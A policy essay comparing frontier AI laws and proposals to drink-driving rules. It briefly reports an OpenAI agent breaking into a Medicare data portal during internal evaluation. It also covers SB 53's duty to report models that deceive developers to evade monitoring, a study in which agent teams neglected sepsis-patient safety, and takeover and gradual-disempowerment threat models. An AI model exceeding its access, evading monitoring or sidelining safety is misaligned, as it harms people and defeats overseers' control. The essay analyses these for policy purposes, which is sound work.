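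Researchers could start with smaller harms. Companies run their models on millions of tasks, so they could check whether the models that did badly in tests before release later went beyond their instructions more often. This would show how test results relate to minor incidents, but it might be a poor guide to disasters. Even for alcohol, drinking raises the risk of a fatal crash much more than the risk of crashes overall.

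## Which AI laws and proposals act before harm, and which wait for it?

Although AI has no equivalent of a breath test, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models that each let the government penalise a developer even if its model has hurt nobody. However, a developer usually breaks the American laws by failing to file a report or keep a promise, and one that honestly describes a large risk may still be allowed to take it. The American laws took this form largely because of a dispute over one California bill.

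### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. In the protocol, they would have had to describe the tests they would run and the results that would be good enough, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and state when they would shut the model down completely.

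The state's attorney general could have sued over a breach of any of these requirements. If a company wrote a clearly inadequate testing plan, the state could have asked a court to fine it, or to order it to shut down or delete the model, before the model had harmed anybody. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If the computing cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

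In a July 2024 letter to a California legislator, Anthropic asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Pre-harm enforcement means a government's power to sue, fine or stop a developer before its system has caused damage. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of deciding how they should prevent hypothetical ones. A court could consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when deciding whether it was liable. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions and that developers were better placed than officials to find them. This is the economists' case for liability, and it has the same weakness, because the threat of having to pay for a catastrophe doesn't fully deter a company that can't afford to.

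Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's requests in August. They dropped a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The attorney general could now seek a fine for an unsafe model only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could still ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

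Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. It considered the injunctions "a vector for overreach". It was also uneasy about mandatory audits, because auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, under binding rules set by a state agency. But it conceded that disclosure alone might not be enough, because companies could announce very weak precautions and face only public disapproval. It added that detailed rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense in as little as two or three years.

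Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but agreed in the veto message that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a risky setting. Newsom argued that it could miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and give the public a false sense of security. Newsom's position was like supporting a drink-driving limit but objecting to what it measures.

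### What the laws now require

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI, and in 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which became law that September. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, finds that the strictest American bills failed while those that resembled what companies already did became law. Unlike SB 1047, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

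| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Can a developer be penalised when nothing has gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | Yes, for a missing or false report or a broken promise |
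| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, on similar grounds |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers, defined by computation and revenue | Similar, plus an independent audit | Civil penalties | Yes, including for having no audit |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add others | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, including for failing to reduce the risk |

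SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to report or disclose. The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own framework.

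A drink-driving law written this way would have each driver choose a personal alcohol limit and post it online. The state could fine drivers who exceeded their own limit, hid a crash or lied about a test. A driver who honestly posted a limit of 0.30 could drive home at 0.25 without breaking the law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, makes a similar complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It points out that a company could declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they matter. A company that regrets a promise can publish a new policy without it. ARI expects that, without outside checks, the state will act only in egregious cases.

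The fines are also small. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had promised to take the $50 million precaution that could prevent a catastrophe. A $1 million fine for breaking that promise would still leave it $49 million better off, so the law depends heavily on companies fearing the publicity.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, among other changes. Developers now have to report some incidents only if they cause harm. The theft of a model's parameters, for instance, counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test and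 shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's legislature came closer to punishing the danger itself when it passed an endangerment offence in the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the act as passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association.

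Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed the ban on risky releases and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", in the words of IAPP's *The new frontier*. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

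Illinois's law is the first of the three to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. CSIS reports that earlier versions of both SB 53 and RAISE contained a similar requirement, but legislators removed it. Audits address part of ARI's complaint, since an outsider can check whether a company keeps its promises. But when a company is audited against its own framework, it still chooses what to promise.

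There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may entrench policies that don't work and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. On this view, it resembles collecting breath samples before setting a legal alcohol limit, and a limit for AI may follow.

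That defence depends on whether later laws follow and whether the state can check what companies tell it. The Carnegie report makes the same point and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

### Europe's duty to reduce the risk

The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. The developer of a model in the systemic-risk category must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks on a European scale. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to do this, even if the model has caused no damage.

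If the Commission's own evaluation of a particular model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can also require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores such a demand risks a fine. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is large enough to make most precautions worth the expense.

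CSIS notes that the European rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. With rules this broad, a developer can't easily tell how much manipulation would be too much. The code of practice leaves developers to define acceptable risk themselves, so a regulator has to argue that a developer did too little. In this respect, the European duty resembles the offence of dangerous driving more than an alcohol limit.

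The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents applies later than its duty to reduce risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the reporting duty depends on the definition of a serious incident, whose scope is uncertain. The Act defines it by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss may therefore not have to be reported, though the developer could still be breaking the law by not reducing the risk it revealed.

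### Britain's offence for one kind of tool

Britain has created something much closer to a possession offence. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which the government introduced as a bill in February 2025, makes it a crime to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used the tool to produce an image.

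Like the American rule on listed germs, this offence covers possession alone. It is easier to justify than that rule in one respect, because a tool built to generate abuse images has no legitimate use comparable to vaccine research. The public therefore loses almost nothing from a ban.

The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool to do. It doesn't cover a general image model merely because an offender could misuse it. If the law covered every model capable of producing such images, it might also cover ordinary design software. Legislators who wanted a similar offence for cyberattacks would face the same problem, since the models that help attackers also help defenders.

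Even this narrow area needed an exception for safety work. Making or possessing abuse images was already a crime, so developers and child-protection groups couldn't lawfully test whether an ordinary model would produce them. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check. A ban on a dangerous condition can also stop people from measuring it, and a law against possessing a model that can help make a biological weapon could do the same.

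### Amodei's change of position

The August 2024 letter suggested that rules like those for aircraft might be appropriate in two or three years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, and he asked for such rules in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that transparency was the right policy when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026.

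Amodei compares AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. American law regulates the three differently. Carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it doesn't. A new airliner needs approval before it carries passengers, and a new drug needs clinical trials and then approval. The comparison could therefore justify anything from a recall power to years of compulsory testing.

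Amodei proposes regulating AI in the way governments regulate aircraft. An outside tester would have to assess every model above a compute threshold for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and wants protection against political favouritism.

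Aviation rules keep a new aircraft on the ground while its design is in doubt. Amodei's proposal would make tests compulsory for AI models and let the government block a model it finds too dangerous, so a model with inconclusive results could still be released. Because capability tests are so uncertain, the rule for inconclusive results might decide more cases than the safety standard itself.

In September, Amodei (2026) turned from releases to the speed of development, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on the pace of the frontier and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI,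 which then does the same. Amodei still rejects a pause because he considers it infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states get ahead.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. A waiting period applies earlier than a release licence because it governs how a company uses a model it has not released.

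The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only safe course is to stop the car. Häggström first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

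The arithmetic supports part of the criticism. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a decisive level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add at most 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days add 12 to 18 months. The longer wait might give evaluators time to find a serious problem. But neither wait reduces the danger unless somebody uses the time to test the model and has the power to act on the results.

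### Federal orders and unfinished bills

As of early December 2026, the US federal government had not required developers to meet a safety standard before releasing a model. According to CSIS, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones.

Mythos changed the administration's tone. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked of an order that would allow the release of powerful models only after they had been "proven safe". Under the order that followed in June, companies could choose whether to give the government access to their models before release. But the same month, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive was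 binding and restricted a capability before a catastrophe, although officials used a power designed for trade and national security.

In late September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the terms as voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the companies as "police yourselves". An accord like this can spread good practice, but a company can drop out without breaking the law.

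Congress has many proposals and no agreement. The main ones would act at very different points:

- In June, the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would put existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
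- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It too would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill that month, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports. A bill they introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid companies to release an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.
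- On a single day in October, one House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, and Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework on catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers both.

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, matters as much to this debate as the new duties do. A federal law that only required disclosure could cancel the Illinois audit requirement. A coalition led by safety and consumer groups therefore asked the Senate to set a minimum and let states go further (ARI and others, 2026). It also asked for binding, government-written standards and compulsory independent audits. Opponents of state laws reply that developers can't sensibly follow fifty different rulebooks. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls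 a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating. So far, though, the three state laws have become more alike.

The politics of AI regulation may soon change without a change in the law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. After the November elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) expected the new Congress to want stricter rules but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

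### Banning what does not exist yet

The strictest proposal is to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

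Governments can ban something that does not yet exist. In 1995 they agreed a treaty against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army was using them in war. They could do this because the negotiators were able to describe such a weapon in advance.

The objection is stronger when it is about definition. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve a training system, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear definition, Lorica isn't sure what such a ban would prohibit. A ban on superintelligence would look like the earliest possible rule, but it would work much like a harm offence if developers could break it only by building a superintelligence. By then, according to the ban's supporters, it may be too late to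 enforce anything.

Supporters therefore need to ban something measurable that comes before superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor large collections of chips. Inspectors could enforce this limit, at least in principle, but it is a tenth of the European threshold and about a twentieth of common estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. To be sure of preventing a catastrophic model, the treaty would ban a great many that have turned out to be safe from catastrophe.

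Whether that is worth it depends on the probability of disaster, and people's estimates of that differ enormously. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone should accept a crude proxy, just as a passenger in Häggström's car should accept a very low speed limit. The loss of useful AI would be much harder to justify for someone who puts the chance at one in a million. The treaty would also have to bind at least China and the United States, since a country that stopped alone might only let another country take the lead.

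### The case against acting early

Some opponents want governments to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that American states should police harmful uses within their borders and leave the national AI market to Congress. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Lorica, who thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low, would also start with existing laws in each industry.

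Regulating AI sector by sector suits many harms. A medical regulator knows more than an AI agency would about what a diagnostic chatbot has to get right. But a banking regulator can only tell banks how to use AI. It has no authority over a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, or over a developer that loses control of a model before any customer has used it. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) takes a more moderate view, that managing the risks in industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, which is a reason to do both.

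Another argument is that early rules will be the wrong ones. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Amodei, who now supports regulation. Anthropic has written safety requirements for its own future models, and Amodei says that a company following a fixed list will very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that matter little, while the list omits large risks. A company can rewrite its own policy in a week, but a legislature may take years. Like Tran's objection to fixed lists of risks, this is a strong argument against putting detailed tests in a statute, but a much weaker one against a general duty to reduce risk or a power to block a release.

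Opponents also accuse the companies asking for rules of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase for Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Compliance costs that a market leader barely notices could drive a small rival out of business. For example, a cost of $20 million a year would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 20% if it earns $100 million.

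Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small companies. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same $20 million would be at most 4% of revenue. But a small company can build a dangerous model too. Exemptions also don't remove the separate worry that if a law makes every developer slow down, the leading developer may stay ahead.

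Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from the same suspicion but reaches a different conclusion. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, so Karpf objects to letting Amodei or the industry decide how fast AI should develop. But Karpf also thinks an unregulated race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". By contrast, Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, wants AI leaders to find their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Letting companies write all the rules is a poor remedy for the worry that they will bend the rules to their advantage.

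Regulatory capture can also weaken laws. In 2024, Anthropic lobbied to remove most pre-harm enforcement from SB 1047 and got much of what it wanted. CSIS reports that RAISE lost its requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence for or against it. A better test is whether the rule would still make sense if the company had opposed it. Independent testing of whether AI models can help with biological weapons easily passes. A waiting period that binds every company equally is harder to judge, because it might protect both the public and the market leader.

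### From harm offence to advance licence

The table starts with measures that apply only after harm occurs and ends with those that apply earliest. It omits the June executive order on access to models and the White House accord because neither requires developers to do anything.

| When the law can act | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After somebody is hurt | House draft to make suits against developers easier | Proposal |
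| After harm or an imminent threat for fines, earlier for court orders | SB 1047 as amended | Vetoed in 2024 |
| When a report is missing or false, or a developer breaks its own safety framework | SB 53 and RAISE | SB 53 in force; RAISE starts in January 2027 |
| The same, or when there is no independent audit | SB 315 | Enacted |
| When a developer takes too little care over a risk | SB 1047 before its amendments; EU AI Act | Vetoed in amended form; in force |
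| When a developer releases a model that is too risky | RAISE as first passed | Amended before it took effect |
| When someone possesses a tool made for abuse images | British offence | Enacted |
| Before or after release, if officials find the model too dangerous | Senate draft; Amodei's June proposal | Proposals |
| Before release, unless the developer has joined a testing programme | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Proposal |
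| Before a developer uses a new model to build the next | Amodei's November waiting period | Proposal |
| Before training, with no licence available | Draft treaty against superintelligence | Proposal |

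## Does the comparison hold when the danger is spread across many uses and actors?

A drunk driver is one person on one trip, and the alcohol doesn't help the driver make it. AI can differ on each of these points. Some of its dangers are diffuse: they are spread over many uses, users and small effects, with no single act or event to blame. Legislatures have found ways to deal with some of these differences in other fields, but other differences undermine most of the comparison.

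### When the dangerous ability is the useful one

The ability to find software flaws is useful, unlike alcohol. Attackers and defenders run the same search, and they can't be told apart until someone uses the result. This is a serious objection to treating a capability like alcohol.

The best reply is that much of the harm depends on who searches for flaws first. Suppose a widely used program has 50 serious flaws, and a new model can find 40 of them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit all 40 at once, while the program's owners need perhaps a month to write the repairs and get customers to install them. If the owners get the model two months early, they can repair all 40 before attackers have it, and attackers who then use it will find nothing new. A rule that gives owners access first can therefore keep most of the benefit and remove much of the danger without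 changing the model's ability. Anthropic took a voluntary step in this direction when it restricted the release of Mythos.

Giving defenders a head start has limits. Customers who never install the repairs are worse off than before, because a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. A rival may release a similar model during the two months. Someone must also decide who counts as a defender, and a large bank is more likely to get early access than the contractor who maintains a small clinic's computers. Such a rule is more like the American controls on listed germs, which let registered laboratories keep the germs, than like an alcohol limit.

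The objection is also weaker for some capabilities than for others. Millions of people use software that needs repairing, but very few need detailed help with making a biological virus spread more easily. A government could restrict that help to a few laboratories and lose much less than it would by restricting the search for software flaws.

### Who is the driver?

An alcohol limit applies to the driver. With AI, one company may train a model and another may build a product on it. A customer then sets the task, and an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, chooses the steps. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it internally, so it was clear which company was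 responsible. If a customer had set the same task through another firm's product built on OpenAI's model, the customer, that firm and OpenAI could have blamed one another.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* predicts billions of agents that merge, split and dissolve, leaving courts to ask "Which AI did it?" It says corporate law solved a similar problem by giving large enterprises a registered name and identifiable assets, so people could sue them. Registering agents could help victims trace them. But victims could collect little from an agent with few assets, so the register would also have to identify a person or company that could pay for the damage or stop the agent.

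When control is divided, the law can still hold each party responsible for its part. The American limits on driving hours bind both the lorry driver and the company that sets the schedule. Similarly, a law could hold a developer responsible for how it trained and tested a model, and a business responsible for the permissions it gave an agent. The usual objection to blaming one person for another's choice is also weaker when the choice is made by a developer's own agent, because the agent isn't a responsible adult like the thief who steals a gun.

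Dividing work among agents can make them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

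No software could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams generally gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with the two least capable ones. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

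Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Telling each programmer it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent the authority to fix any part of the program and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole team.

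The study tested only Claude models, on tasks where safety competed with another goal, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on the news task. Its results for teams of AI agents also may not apply to companies. Still, they are a reason to be wary of laws that make developers, deployers and customers all vaguely responsible for safety. And just as a driving test doesn't show how well a haulage company is run, testing a model on its own may not show how a team of copies will behave.

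### A trip without an end

A drunk driver's offence ends with the trip, but a developer trains a model over months, copies it onto thousands of machines, and keeps changing it while people use it continuously. A rule that applies at release has to define what counts as a new model, and it may apply too late. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during internal training and evaluation, so requiring a licence to release the model would not have prevented the break-in.

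Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare two ways of regulating risky products. A regulator can approve a drug once because the maker's later actions don't usually make pills that have left the factory more dangerous. A bank's services can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail, so much of the regulation applies to the bank itself and continues for as long as it operates. AI is more like banking in this respect, because attackers keep finding new ways past a model's safeguards and the developer has to keep responding.

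Under one proposal, a developer could report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to add substantially to either capability or risk. This duty would apply whether or not the company called the result a new model. Drink-driving law has no such duty, but chemical plants in Europe already have continuing duties of this kind.

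### Harm that no single act causes

Unlike a crash, some serious harms build up from many contributions that are harmless or nearly harmless on their own. Feinberg discussed these accumulative harms in *Harm to Others*, and pollution is the standard example. Suppose 1,000 factories each release a tonne of a chemical every year into a river that can safely absorb 600 tonnes. The fish die, but closing any one factory would not have saved them, because the other 999 would still have released too much.

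Punishing only the harm doesn't work here, because a prosecutor normally has to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant, and every factory can show that it would have happened anyway. A per se limit isn't much better. No factory would exceed a limit of two tonnes each. A limit of 0.6 tonnes would protect the river at first, but if another 500 factories opened, the total would rise to 900 tonnes even if every factory obeyed the law.

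Feinberg proposed that a legislature decide how much total pollution is tolerable, then use licences to divide that amount among activities according to their value. A factory that exceeds its share does wrong by breaking a fair scheme, even if its own excess makes no difference to the harm done. Duff and Marshall give a similar reason for convicting a driver who is still safe at a blood alcohol level of 0.081, just over the 0.08 limit.

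Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic shocks gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes another way harm could accumulate. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over the work of employees, officials and soldiers, institutions may need people less and serve them worse, even if each replacement seemed sensible at the time.

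Both accounts are about what could happen, and they are hard to test. People may also notice the trend and reverse it, as many countries did with river pollution. But if either account is right, the harm could occur without any developer crossing a capability threshold or causing an identifiable disaster.

Dependence on a shared model is a more concrete example. Suppose 200 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. If the systems are different and fail independently, one hospital has a failure every five days on average, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 200 use the same model, they all fail on the same day, once every 1,000 days on average. Each hospital's risk is identical in the two cases, so any limit on an individual hospital's risk would either allow both or forbid both.

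A cap could limit danger that is spread across many uses and actors. Regulators could restrict how much of an essential service depends on one model, much as banking rules restrict how much a bank may lend to a single borrower. They could also monitor totals that no individual user can see, such as the share of benefit decisions that officials leave to AI. Some duties would suit the developer best, because it knows how many hospitals use its model and the individual hospitals don't. For gradual disempowerment, however, nobody knows what the equivalent of 600 tonnes would be, or even what to count, so monitoring would have to come before any cap.

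### Is the danger in the model or in its use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that models are the right thing to regulate. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of a persuasive email. The model that writes it lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so the developer can't prevent the fraud without also blocking the marketing. Email filters have more of that context and can do more to stop the fraud. On this view, the comparison with alcohol fails because alcohol makes any driver worse, while the email is dangerous only if someone uses it for fraud.

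The essay recommends resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. On the roads, resilience includes seat belts and crash barriers, which protect people from drunk, tired and careless drivers alike. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for resilience because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence, and they call resilience the most neglected. They also announce a research organisation they are founding to work on these ideas.

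Unlike rules for developers, resilience works against models the government doesn't control. Suppose a country's own developers supply the models behind 60% of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a strict law prevents half of those attacks. The total number of attacks falls by 30%. Suppose also that better backups and faster repairs reduce the damage from every attack by 40%, including attacks that use stolen or foreign models. Together, the two measures reduce the expected damage by 58%.

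But someone has to pay for the backups before anything goes wrong, and recommending new computers doesn't help a clinic that can't afford them. In practice, much of resilience is either public spending or regulation that applies before harm occurs and places duties on potential victims instead of developers. Resilience also works best when people can repair the damage. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but no recovery effort can reverse the deaths from an epidemic.

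In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, written for Fortune, Stoica (2026) compares AI regulation to criminal law, which punishes people for what they do, not for what they are capable of doing. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several technology companies, argues that no test before release can anticipate every task, setting and tool, including tools that don't exist yet. Stoica would keep such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Duties would increase with a system's impact and autonomy, and companies that monitored their systems and disclosed incidents in good faith would get legal protection.

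The case for continuous assessment is strong, and the incidents of 2026 support it. The comparison with people is less convincing. Driving is one of Stoica's examples of a well-regulated activity, and there the law acts on a dangerous condition, drunkenness, before it causes harm. Stoica is right that an ability to do harm is not like being drunk, since nobody is banned from driving for being skilled at it. But a dangerous person is one person, while a fault in a model is present in every copy. If a million copies each have a one in a million chance of causing serious harm on a given day, they will cause about one serious harm a day from the start, before an assessor can notice a pattern.

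### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to focus on the companies that develop frontier AI instead of on models or uses. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research into broadly capable AI. Spending that much would bring a developer under the rules without being an offence, just as running lorries brings a company under the rules on driving hours.

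They give examples of dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let another country build a powerful model, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a highly capable agent and the other is weak but contains secret information about making biological weapons. If the rules applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

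Regulating the developer's conduct answers part of the argument about use. A developer can't know what every customer intends, but it does know whether it has isolated its tests, followed up its alerts and protected its models from theft. Rules about that conduct are more like rules about how somebody drives than rules about how powerful the engine is. They also make it possible again to blame a particular person or company.

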